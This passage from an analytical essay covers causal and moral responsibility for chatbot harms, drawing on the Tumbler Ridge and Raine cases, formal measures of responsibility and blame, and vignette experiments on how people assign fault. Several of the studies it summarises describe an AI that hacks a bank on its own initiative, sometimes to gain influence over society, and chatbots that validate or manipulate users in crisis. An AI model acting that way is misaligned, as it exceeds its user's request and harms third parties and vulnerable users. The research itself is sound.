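If ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar nothing that mattered, then OpenAI at most failed to protect the victims, which most people consider less serious than harming them. The same distinction arises with users. A supportive reply would have saved Ben, one of the three invented users who received a validating reply, but he would also have come to harm without the chatbot. Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern give a way to draw the line in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Roughly, an act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

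- The outcome is worse for the person than a default, meaning a level of well-being that serves as the baseline.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Ben's outcome was no worse than it would have been without the chatbot, so if that is the default, the chatbot only failed to help him. If the default is instead how he would have fared with a competent adviser, the validating reply harmed him.

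The no-chatbot default gives the wrong answer in cases of preemption. A poisoner harms the victim even if a second poisoner was waiting outside. Likewise, a chatbot can harm a user who would otherwise have found the same validation on a forum. But because that user would have come to harm without the chatbot, this default implies that the chatbot did no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern avoid this by allowing defaults other than what would have happened, and they leave the choice to context.

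For a chatbot, a sensible default is the user's state when the conversation began, and the reply should be compared with a refusal. The forum user ended up worse off than that default, and the chatbot's reply was a cause of this even though the forum was available as a backup, so the chatbot harmed the user. It did not harm Ben, because his crisis would have followed the same course after a refusal. We should compare the reply with a supportive one only if the user was owed support, perhaps because the developer advertised it or because the product had replaced other people in the user's life. A company that builds a chatbot to be a confidant has a weaker claim that it was only a bystander.

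This definition of harm doesn't settle the Tumbler Ridge case. The natural default for the victims is that they go to school and come home. If a call would have saved them, OpenAI's silence meets both conditions, but so does the silence of anyone else who could have made an effective call. The definition therefore again includes all the omissions we wanted to set aside, and the case against OpenAI still has to rest on what it knew and what its duties were.

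### How close a failure came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). An event that was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise its degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes we would have to make before the outcome depended on the event. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change before any single vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Holding something at its actual value does not count as a change, so the chatbot's reply still has a degree of 1 when a forum stands in reserve.

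Suppose a chatbot's three safeguards all failed, and any one of them would have prevented a harm if it had worked. Each failure then has k = 0 and a degree of 1. Now suppose there are two safeguards that work only together, such as software that flags dangerous conversations and a person who reads the flags. If both failed, repairing one would prevent the harm only if the other were also repaired, so each failure has k = 1 and a degree of 1/2.

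The numbers for the three failures add up to 3, and those for the six winning votes add up to 6, so they are not shares of a total. Dividing a total, such as a sum of money that several parties must pay, requires a different method. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort. To apply it here, we start with every safeguard working, let them fail one at a time, and note which failure brings about the harm. We repeat this for every possible order, and each failure's share is the fraction of orders in which it brings about the harm.

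| What would have prevented the harm | Degree of responsibility of each failure | Shapley value of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three safeguards | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two safeguards together | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Any two of three safeguards | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A refusal, or a flag and a response together | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

In the last row, the chatbot should have refused, the software should have flagged the conversation and a person should have responded to the flag, but none of them did. A refusal alone would have prevented the harm, so its absence has a degree of 1. The three failures can occur in six orders. In the four orders where the missing refusal comes second or third, it brings about the harm. In the other two, the second failure does, which is the missing flag in one order and the missing response in the other.

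The choice of method affects how much a defendant gains by blaming others. If a fourth safeguard also failed, and it too could have prevented the harm alone, each Shapley value in the first row falls from 1/3 to 1/4, but each degree of responsibility stays at 1. Weichel reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) that OpenAI sought dismissal because the lawsuits involve British Columbia's police, mental-health care, firearms rules and schools. The company was arguing about where the case belongs, but it could easily use the same list to name others who might have prevented the attack. If a call from OpenAI would have been enough to prevent it, and the police keeping the gun from the shooter would also have been enough, both failures have a degree of 1, and the police's failure doesn't reduce OpenAI's degree. If prevention would have taken both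 a call and more cautious police, each failure has a degree of 1/2. If a call would have made no difference even with more cautious police, OpenAI's failure to call has a degree of 0.

Degrees of responsibility depend on how finely we divide up a company's conduct, which creates a loophole. A company might argue that a skipped test made no difference because it would have launched the chatbot whatever the results were. Preventing the harm would then have required both running the test and being willing to act on it, so each failure scores only 1/2. But both failures belong to the same company. If we treat its whole approach to safety as one variable, a single change would have prevented the harm, and the score is 1. That seems right, because a company's willingness to ignore a warning is hardly a defence for skipping the test.

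The measure also gives every change the same weight. Rewriting one line of a chatbot's instructions and talking a determined killer out of a plan each add 1 to k. The number is best read as a summary of a case's structure, and how much it was fair to expect of each party should be judged separately.

### What the developer believed beforehand

A developer can be fully responsible in this sense for a harm that nobody could have expected. Chockler and Halpern therefore define degree of blame separately. It is the average of the agent's degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable the agent thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but all ten have a degree of blame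 of 1/10.

Suppose a developer is about to launch a chatbot without a safeguard that ends dangerous conversations. The developer then receives a test report showing that the chatbot's refusals break down in long conversations.

| What might happen without the safeguard | Degree of responsibility | Probability before the report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm that it would have helped to prevent | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
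| A harm that it would have prevented together with one other missing safeguard | 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| A harm that it alone would have prevented | 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The degree of blame for launching is 0.08 × 1/2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.06 before the report and 0.40 × 1/2 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.50 after it. The developer has much less of an excuse after the report, even though the chatbot and any harm that follows are the same.

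A developer that never commissions the report keeps its blame at 0.06, so it benefits from ignorance. Chockler and Halpern answer that we can also use the beliefs the agent *should* have had, as we do with a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading about its side effects. The charge that OpenAI cut its testing short therefore matters even if the tests would have changed nothing, because it affects which beliefs we should use to judge the company.

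O'Leary's letter stresses what OpenAI could see in June 2025, and we should judge blame by that rather than by what happened in February. But if the investigators did conclude that there was a credible threat to real people, the company had reason to think harm was much more likely than the letter suggests. OpenAI's degree of blame depends most on what the reviewers wrote that June, while its degree of responsibility depends most on what the police would have done.

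### Avoiding harm and avoiding being its cause

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers defines an agent as morally responsible for an outcome if the agent had control over an action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that some other action would have avoided this responsibility. He wrote the definition to suit AI systems as well as people, so it requires very little. A program has control over an action if the action results from the program running correctly. Beckers treats responsibility in this sense as weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it.

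The definition is circular because the part about belief mentions responsibility. Beckers compares two ways to fill in that part. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees require agents to minimize the probability that they *cause* the outcome, while Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in defining blameworthiness, consider whether an agent minimized the probability that the outcome *occurs*.

A developer can reduce the harm done through its chatbot's conversations and still leave more users harmed overall. In a hypothetical group of 100 users in crisis, a chatbot can either keep talking or refuse. Three users will come to harm either way, through the chatbot's validation if it keeps talking and through a forum's validation if it refuses. One more will come to harm only if it keeps talking, and two others, who depend on it, only if it refuses. In total, four users are harmed if the chatbot keeps talking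 and five if it refuses.

| | Keep talking | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Users who come to harm | 4 | 5 |
| Users whose harm the chatbot causes | 4 | 2 |

A developer that wants to cause as little harm as possible will have the chatbot refuse, even though one more person will then come to harm. Beckers argues that an agent should first minimize the probability of the harm, and should minimize the probability of causing it only where that does not make the harm more likely. This is the better rule for chatbots because a company worried about lawsuits already has a strong motive to end any conversation that might later appear in a complaint, whatever happens to the user next.

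### Unpredictable replies and the responsibility gap

All these conditions assume that the developer could foresee something. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. When its behaviour comes from what it has learned and not from rules that somebody wrote, neither its maker nor its user can do this. The machine isn't the kind of thing we can blame, so there may be harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

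Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think that the idea of a responsibility gap combines several problems. There may be nobody whom it is fair to blame, and nobody who can explain to a family or the public why the machine did what it did. The engineers may also not regard preventing such harms as their job. With chatbots, the lack of explanation seems the most serious problem, since nobody can say exactly why a model produced one sentence and not another, but someone may still be to blame. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the gap hardly arises, at least for the decision not to call the police, because people at OpenAI made that decision after a human review.

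The unpredictability of individual replies also gives developers only a limited excuse. Suppose that a chatbot has 50 million conversations a day, and that one in ten million ends in a serious harm that a safeguard would have prevented. The developer cannot tell which conversations will go wrong, but it should expect about five such harms a day. Assessing the developer's degree of blame requires only these probabilities. Unpredictability is a stronger excuse for a new kind of harm, but only until the company receives reports of it.

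*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) develops this reply. It starts from a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm, then compares chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men. Goethe had chosen every word, but he could not change the copies that readers already had or see how they were responding to the book. The makers of online games control less of what happens, since players make choices, but they can watch for harmful patterns and change the rules. A chatbot's developer has the least control over the exact words, but Voinea and colleagues conclude that it is the most responsible, because it can monitor individual conversations and change the product at any time. For example, when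 the company behind the companion chatbot Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it updated them.

Users help shape these conversations, but developers design features that make it harder for them to remember that they are not talking to a person, especially if they are children or teenagers. Developers give chatbots memories, stable personalities and an interface like a messaging app, and a companion chatbot may tell a user how much it missed them. A developer who builds in such features cannot treat a user's confusion as bad luck. Flattery was also foreseeable. Voinea and colleagues cite research on it from 2023, the year before OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

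Their argument partly assumes that users treat chatbots as fictional characters in a game of make-believe. This describes someone with a chatbot boyfriend better than a student who wants help with homework, or Soelberg, who seems to have believed what he read. But the argument from monitoring and control doesn't depend on this assumption. A more serious difficulty is that the better a company can watch its users, the more it is responsible for, so the argument encourages companies to read more private conversations. Voinea and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring software handles sarcasm and context poorly, and that some harms will remain unforeseeable. The argument applies much less to a developer that lets people download a model and run it on their own computers. That developer is closer to Goethe, since it can neither see the conversations nor recall the copies, and its responsibility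 depends mostly on what it could foresee at release.

Where a company does keep control, Voinea and colleagues require it to take reasonable steps against the harms it can foresee, but not to prevent every harm. It must keep taking such steps as it learns more. If a chatbot still repeatedly causes grave harms, reasonable care may mean restricting it to closely supervised settings or withdrawing it.

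## Experiments on how people judge chatbots, users and developers

Voinea and colleagues hold a chatbot's developer most responsible because it keeps control of the product, but jurors and newspaper readers may disagree. Psychologists have used short stories, called vignettes, to test how ordinary people judge harms to which an AI system and one or more people contribute. Participants rate how much each caused the harm and how much each is to blame.

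An early experiment found that the label "AI" by itself affects how much responsibility people assign to a device. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the assistant 47 points higher if it had been active than if it had been inactive, and the driver 28 points lower. The researchers described the device to 194 other people without mentioning AI, and this group did not rate it higher when it was active. Participants in the main study still firmly agreed that the AI assistant was just a tool.

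### An AI that robs a bank

The most detailed experiments on AI and causal judgment, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), use a story about a robbery. A user asks a powerful AI to "generate money quickly". The AI works out for itself that the best way is to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

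In the first experiment, 50 people rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100. On average, the AI scored higher than Henry for causality (80.4 against 42.2), blame (78.4 against 45.0) and how well it could have foreseen the losses (67.9 against 38.1). Participants put the likelihood of the losses at 16.1 without the AI's contribution and 38.3 without Henry's.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Henry orders it to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank. In another, he makes the same vague request as before. In a third, he asks for nothing and only confides that he wants to fund a political campaign. The AI then concludes that money would increase its own influence over society, and hacks the bank. Later experiments swapped the roles, added a developer and split the AI into two parts. These are the average causality ratings:

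| Experiment | What happens | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| 2 | Henry orders the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| 2 | Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| 2 | Henry confides in the AI, which sets its own goal | 48.1 | 78.2 | – |
| 3 | The AI orders the hacking and Henry does it | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
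| 3 | The AI tells Henry to make money and he decides to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| 4 | Henry orders the hacking; the developer had ignored test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | Henry asks for money; the developer had not tested enough | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | Henry orders the hacking; the AI has two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (language model), 56.7 (tool) | – |
| 5 | Henry asks for money; the AI has two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (tool) | – |

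Henry's order reversed the result of the first experiment. Blame ratings mostly followed causality ratings, but participants rated the AI that obeyed him 62.2 for causality and only 47.5 for blame. They apparently saw it as a cause without blaming it to the same degree.

Whether the AI chose the crime affected people's ratings, but letting it also choose the goal that the crime served changed them very little. Henry's rating in the third version is surprisingly high, since he only talked about his ambitions. This suggests that people may see a user who merely confides in a chatbot as a substantial cause of what follows, although the story does state that the conversation triggered the AI's behaviour.

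Some of the sample sizes that Carro and Lagnado report are inconsistent. They report recruiting 159 people for the second experiment but analysing 162. They recruited 160 for each of the third and fifth, but some of their tests imply samples of 168 and 161, respectively. The main text also prints a paragraph of results from the fifth experiment in place of those from the fourth, although the appendix has the correct ones. These errors are very unlikely to account for differences of 20 or 30 points, but smaller differences warrant more caution.

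### When the AI gives the order

The third experiment most closely resembles the lawsuits over chatbots, because the AI supplies only words and Henry does the hacking. Participants gave Henry a causality score of 84.4 when the AI had ordered the crime and 92.7 when it had only told him to make money quickly. People seem to give most weight to the person who acts, as the voluntary-act principle would suggest. But participants still gave the AI that ordered the crime a score of 56.3, so they did not think Henry's choice eliminated its contribution.

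When the AI mentioned no crime, its rating fell to 27.4. If people judge real chatbots in the same way, their judgments will depend heavily on whether the chatbot proposed the harmful act or only said something that led the user to think of it. The story's wording may exaggerate the difference, because the AI is called "rogue" only in the version where it orders the hacking. Henry is also a capable adult who robs a bank, so his high ratings are weak evidence of how people would judge a 16-year-old in crisis or a man who believed his mother was poisoning him.

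Swapping the roles also lets us compare a human with an AI that did the same thing. Henry scored higher in every case:

| Conduct | Henry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the hacking | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out the order | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asking only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Deciding to hack after a vague request | 92.7 | 79.5 |

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as more autonomous than an AI. Henry could have refused the order, whereas an AI that hacks a bank may look like a machine doing what its user told it to do.

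### Adding a developer

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado gave the AI a developer who was also at fault. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, the developer learned from tests before release that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer at 77.9 for causality, not significantly below Henry at 85.7. In the version with the vague request, the developer had not tested the AI thoroughly enough. Participants rated the developer at 81.8 for causality, slightly above the AI that did the hacking, and also gave the developer the most blame.

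Participants blamed the developer about as much for failing to test properly (82.2) as for ignoring a test result (77.8), although they thought it could foresee the losses much better when it had ignored a result (80.8 against 61.7). Like Chockler and Halpern, they seem to have judged the developer partly by what it should have known. OpenAI may therefore gain little by arguing to a jury that it did not know what further testing would have revealed.

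Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered the human user's rating but not the AI's. In the version with the vague request, the causality rating of Henry, the user, fell from 50.9 to 38.1, while the AI's fell from 79.5 to 73.3, which was not a significant change. They conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge other humans.

The evidence for this is weak because the two groups read stories that differed in more than the developer. The story without the developer mentioned Henry's political campaign, and the one with the developer did not. The first experiment's story also left out the campaign, and its participants rated Henry 42.2 and the AI 80.4. Measured against those ratings, the developer's presence lowered Henry's rating by about 4 points and the AI's by about 7. An experiment that varied only whether the story included the developer would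 test this directly.

Participants' estimates of what would have happened without Henry are also puzzling. When he ordered the hacking, they put the likelihood of the losses without his contribution at 58.8 if the story included a developer and 24.0 if it didn't. Yet they gave him the highest causality rating in the version with the developer. Perhaps they reasoned that if a company releases an AI that can rob banks, somebody else will ask it to if Henry doesn't. That would make Henry's order a case of preemption, and participants, like most philosophers, still judged him to be a cause.

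The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. After a vague request, people rated the tool 78.4, the model 68.7 and Henry only 25.0. The tool's rating was almost as high as the undivided AI's 79.5. Carro and Lagnado report that the split made people see the AI as less of a cause, but they compare the undivided AI with the language model alone. Describing a product as several components may do more to shift attention away from the user than to protect the company that makes it.

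### A patient who self-harmed

Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, came closest to testing a harm that follows a conversation. They gave 298 people a story about a patient who struggles with her mental health. A clinician named Carol refers her either to BeBetter, a virtual mental health assistant, or to a telephone helpline, where a man named Ben takes her call. Alex, who founded the organization in both versions, either leads the AI's development or trains the helpline's staff. The patient harms herself a few hours after the conversation.

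The researchers also varied how the therapist (BeBetter or Ben) treated her. In the most empathetic version, the therapist calmed her and guided her through breathing exercises. In another, the therapist followed a script without adapting to what she said, and in the last, the therapist showed no care. Participants rated causality, blame and foreseeability for the therapist, Alex and Carol from 0 to 100.

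Participants did not judge the AI therapist significantly differently from the human one for causality or blame, however the therapist behaved. The therapist's behaviour had more effect, with ratings of causality and blame highest when the therapist was uncaring and lowest when the therapist was empathetic. Participants also thought the patient was most likely to have harmed herself anyway when the therapist was empathetic. They may have inferred that someone who self-harms after empathetic help must already have been determined to do so.

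A developer could use the same inference in court by pointing to every supportive message its chatbot wrote. But participants in this experiment did not judge a therapist who gave both supportive and harmful replies, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam Raine.

The type of therapist did affect how people judged Alex. When Ben followed a script or was uncaring, participants saw him as more of a cause than his trainer. They made no significant distinction between BeBetter and its developer at any level of empathy. They also thought the developer could foresee the harm better than the AI could, unless the AI was empathetic. It seems natural to trace a program's behaviour back to its designer, whereas Ben could still have decided to be kind despite his training.

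The researchers could easily have missed moderate differences, because they had only about 50 readers for each version of the story and corrected strictly for making many comparisons. A result of "no significant difference" therefore does not mean that the ratings were equal.

Qiao and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the patient because the subject was too sensitive, but some mentioned her anyway. When the therapist had been empathetic, 23.9% of the written explanations mentioned the patient's own action, compared with 4% when the therapist had been uncaring. So people may attend more to the user's choice when they find little fault with the chatbot. It was reasonable not to ask participants to blame someone for self-harm, but a jury in a case like the Raines' may have to consider whether the user was to blame.

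### Bad advice, warnings and wording

Experiments on advice have included the person who follows it. In one story from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a man wants to lose weight. A friend gives him a diet that an AI wrote, along with the AI's warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The friend also suggests a weekly fast. The man knows he has a kidney condition but follows both suggestions without seeing a doctor. The diet is safe, but the fast puts him in hospital.

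Participants assigned the AI any fault in only 9.5% of their answers about the diet story, compared with 37.1% for a story in which an AI deleted a shop owner's data without asking. When they later had to divide the fault in the diet story among the man, his friend and the company behind the AI, they gave the man 64.3% on average, although the researchers had written the story to suggest 50%.

This looks encouraging for developers who rely on warnings, but it may not apply to measures such as giving a crisis line number. The AI's warning named the specific danger that put the man in hospital, and he was calm enough to consider it.

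People are less forgiving when the chatbot seems to have manipulated the user. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which people judged several kinds of manipulative chatbot behaviour. When a chatbot feigned authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the chatbot and 2 the user. One participant thought the company's disclaimer created a "grey area", because both the model and the company seemed responsible.

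The wording of a story can also affect these judgments. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told people about a "Dr. AI" that gave dangerous health advice. Describing it as an agent that acted, rather than as an instrument that somebody used, changed how participants assigned responsibility. When Henry makes his vague request in Carro and Lagnado's story, they write that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. These phrases present the AI as an agent, which may explain some of its high rating.

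Newspapers and lawyers can describe the same event as "ChatGPT encouraged him" or as "OpenAI released a product that generated encouragement." The first wording is shorter and more vivid, but people who want the public to think about the company's decisions should be wary of it because it leaves the company out.

### Why the findings conflict

Researchers disagree about whether people judge AI systems more harshly than humans. In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025), 321 people judged the results of decisions that a person and an AI had made together, and overall they tended to hold the AI more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found, in four experiments about lending with 1,801 people, that working with an AI can make a human seem more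 responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that people attributed similar levels of causal responsibility and blame to AI and human advisers on bail.

Some of these conflicts disappear once we ask whom the researchers compared:

| Setting | Comparison | Who received more responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bank hacking after a vague request (Carro and Lagnado) | AI and user in the same story | The AI |
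| Bank hacking, same conduct (Carro and Lagnado) | AI and human in the same role | The human |
| Everyday decisions (Brailsford and colleagues) | AI and its human partner | The AI |
| Car crash (Longin and colleagues) | Active AI assistant and driver | The driver |
| Therapy (Qiao and colleagues) | AI and human in the same role | No clear difference |
| Bail decisions (Lima and colleagues) | AI and human in the same role | Similar |
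| Lending (Nyilasy and colleagues) | Human with and without an AI teammate | The human with the AI |

The first two rows come from the same experiments. People gave the AI more responsibility than the user who set it going, but less than they would have given a human who hacked the bank. Whether people blame AI "more" or "less" therefore depends on whether it is compared with the user or with a human hacker.

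The results on lending and driving can also both be true. People may hold a person less responsible for acting with an AI than for acting alone, but more responsible than for acting with a human colleague.

The comparison still does not explain why an order from Henry reverses the ranking between him and the AI. Closeness to the harm cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI does the hacking in both versions. Carro and Lagnado cite an experiment with two humans in which people saw the one who carried out the deed as more of a cause than the one who ordered it. The tool's higher rating than the language model's fits the same pattern. Closeness seems to matter when both parties are human or both are machines, but a human who commands a machine can be rated as more of a cause than the machine despite being further from the harm.

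Norm violations explain more of the ratings. When the request is vague, only the AI breaks the law, and it gets the higher rating. A developer that neglects its tests also gets a high rating, even though it is far from the hacking. But when Henry orders the crime, both he and the AI do something forbidden, and norms alone do not predict that his rating will be so much higher.

Henry's intention might explain his higher rating, since he wants the bank's money and the AI may only be following his instruction. But he also gets the higher rating when the AI gives the order and he obeys, even though the AI in that version clearly wants the money for its own political campaign.

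The remaining explanation is autonomy. If people assume that a human can refuse an order and a machine cannot, they will give Henry the higher rating whichever of them gives the order. This explains the overall pattern best, but it doesn't easily fit one result. The AI that chose its own goal was the most autonomous, yet it was rated no higher than the AI that chose only the means. Autonomy may raise an AI's rating once the AI chooses the harmful act, with no further increase if it also chooses the goal. Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control participants thought each party had, so this remains a guess.

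In a chatbot case, much would then depend on who first introduced the harmful idea. This may be unclear in a long conversation, because a user hints at something, the chatbot puts it into words and the user adopts it. Each side can select the part of the transcript that makes the other seem to have introduced the idea.

Autonomy does not explain every difference between settings. Qiao and colleagues found no clear difference between a human and an AI in the same role, although people presumably regard a human therapist as more autonomous. Perhaps their participants expected any therapist to notice distress and judged both by that standard. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret earlier results. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2021 experiment by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer as evidence that people blame a robot less than a human for the same decision, while Nguyen and colleagues describe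 the two as receiving relatively similar blame in that experiment.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A jury cannot assign fault to a chatbot, because a chatbot is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign the fault they would otherwise give to the AI. They taught 199 Americans a simplified version of the legal idea of fault and asked them to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI in two of four stories. They then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked participants to divide it again among the other three.

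Thirty-six percent of participants had assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. One of them wrote afterwards, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." But in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share moved to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it going to the creator.

That count includes people who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Suppose a participant first gives 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same proportions give about 12%, 47% and 41%. The victim's and user's shares rise, but the participant has not changed their mind about how the three compare. Another participant who began with the same numbers ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell. In 26 of 95 answers (27%),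 the victim, the user or both gained more than scaling would explain.

No participants divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so some of these shifts may be people changing their minds. But if the effect is real, it could be worse in the suicide cases. The victim and the user were different people in Nguyen and colleagues' stories, whereas Adam Raine was both, so any blame that moved from ChatGPT to the user or the victim would fall on him.

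The researchers suggest making any company or user who was careless with generative AI liable for all of the victim's compensation, minus a deduction for the victim's own fault. This would help victims when jurors shift blame to a user with no money, but not when they shift it to the victim, so it is a poor remedy when the victim is also the user. It might work better to explain at the start of a trial that jurors should judge the company's decisions about the chatbot. Fewer jurors might then assign a share of the blame to the chatbot and have to reassign it to someone else.

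### From online ratings to a verdict

These experiments are an uncertain guide to what a jury would do. Qiao and colleagues' participants spent about six minutes on the task. Carro and Lagnado recruited people in Britain and the United States through the website Prolific, which Nguyen and colleagues used to recruit Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. None of these participants discussed the case with anyone, as jurors would. A juror who blames the machine would have to defend that view to the others, who might change the juror's mind or agree.

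The stories also state as fact what a trial would have to establish. Carro and Lagnado's story begins "Investigations confirmed" and tells the reader exactly what Henry asked and what the AI did, whereas a jury in the Raine case would have to form its own view from months of conversation. Experiments that use short stories cannot test how people respond to a transcript in which a chatbot is kind on most days and dangerous on a few.

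The results still matter to lawyers because courts often leave causation to common sense, so a pattern of judgment found in several experiments may well appear in a verdict. The developer's high ratings suggest that jurors will not readily accept the chatbot's independence as an excuse for the developer. Jurors may also harshly judge a user who acted, especially if the chatbot did not propose the act.

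But predicting whom people will blame doesn't settle whom they ought to blame. Carro and Lagnado think the developer's high ratings count against the responsibility gap, but the gap concerns whom we can fairly hold responsible, and people can blame a developer unfairly. A majority can also be inconsistent, as when Longin and colleagues' participants called something a tool but still held it responsible.

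It would be better to ask which popular judgments we can still defend once we know what produced them. We can defend the view that a developer should be held responsible for a danger it failed to test for, because the developer could have found the danger and made changes. But if people shift blame to the victim because the chatbot cannot be sued, their judgment is unjustified, since the chatbot's legal status has no bearing on what the victim did.

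## Evidence that a chatbot made the difference in a particular case

Lawyers and epidemiologists distinguish general causation, whether something can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular case. The claim that a chatbot's replies deepened Adam Raine's suicidal crisis depends on whether such replies can have that effect, but showing that they tend to would not establish that they did in his case.

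### From many users to one

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) show how much we can infer about one person's case from statistics about many people. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an exposure passes the but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred.

If the exposure is regular use of a chatbot, the relative risk (RR) is the rate of harm among users divided by the rate among non-users. The probability of necessity is then

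(RR − 1)/RR

on two assumptions. The exposure must be unconfounded, which means that users and non-users would have come to harm at the same rate if both groups had used the chatbot, or if neither had. It must also never be protective, which means that the chatbot never saves anyone who would otherwise have come to harm.

Suppose that 3 in every 100,000 users come to harm, compared with 2 in every 100,000 non-users. The relative risk is 1.5, so the probability of necessity is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. This means that two of every three harmed users would have come to harm even without the chatbot.

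Without the second assumption, Tian and Pearl can give only a range. If p is the rate among users and q is the lower rate among non-users, the probability of necessity lies between

(p − q)/p and min(p, 1 − q)/p

In the example, the lower bound is still 1/3, but the upper bound is 0.00003/0.00003 = 1. Each row of the next table describes what might happen among 100,000 users, and every row gives 3 harms with the chatbot and 2 without it.

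| Users the chatbot saves | Users who come to harm either way | Users who come to harm only because of the chatbot | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Even a perfect trial could not distinguish between these rows, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. Population data alone therefore cannot show whether the chatbot made the difference in a particular case.

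Chatbots probably protect some users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a well-being app called Flourish, reports that students' sense of belonging improved in the groups that had the app and stayed roughly flat in the group that did not. Some people must also have called a crisis line because a chatbot told them to. But if a developer argues that its chatbot saves lives, and the two rates stay the same, each additional user it saved means one additional user it harmed.

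Courts have often asked for a relative risk above 2, which Tian and Pearl call a conservative reading of "more probable than not". If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 means the exposure was probably necessary for the harm, because the lower bound on the probability of necessity is above one half. A lower relative risk does not show that the exposure probably wasn't necessary.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) proves that facts about the person can narrow the range. Suppose that half the users and half the non-users in the example are teenagers. Among the teenagers, 2 users and no non-users come to harm, and among the adults, 1 user and 2 non-users do. The lower bound is then 1 for a teenage user who came to harm, because no teenager comes to harm without the chatbot, and 0 for an adult user who did. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with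 Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds further by using whatever researchers know about which variables affect which. But nobody has reliable rates of harm for narrow groups, such as 16-year-olds who have just started a new medication.

Like the but-for test, the probability of necessity fails in cases of preemption. Tian and Pearl accept that their measure is too crude for causal chains with several stages.

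### When distress comes first

People in distress may seek out chatbots, which would make chatbots look dangerous even if they had no effect. Suppose that 30,000 of 100,000 users and 20,000 of 100,000 non-users are in distress, and that one in 10,000 distressed people comes to harm whether or not they use a chatbot. Then 3 users and 2 non-users come to harm. These are the same figures as before, so the formula again gives 1/3, but the true answer is 0 because chatbots caused none of the harm.

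If the chatbot is never protective, Tian and Pearl can correct for this. The probability of necessity is

(harms that occurred − harms if nobody had been exposed) ÷ harms among the exposed

Here it is (5 − 5)/3 = 0.

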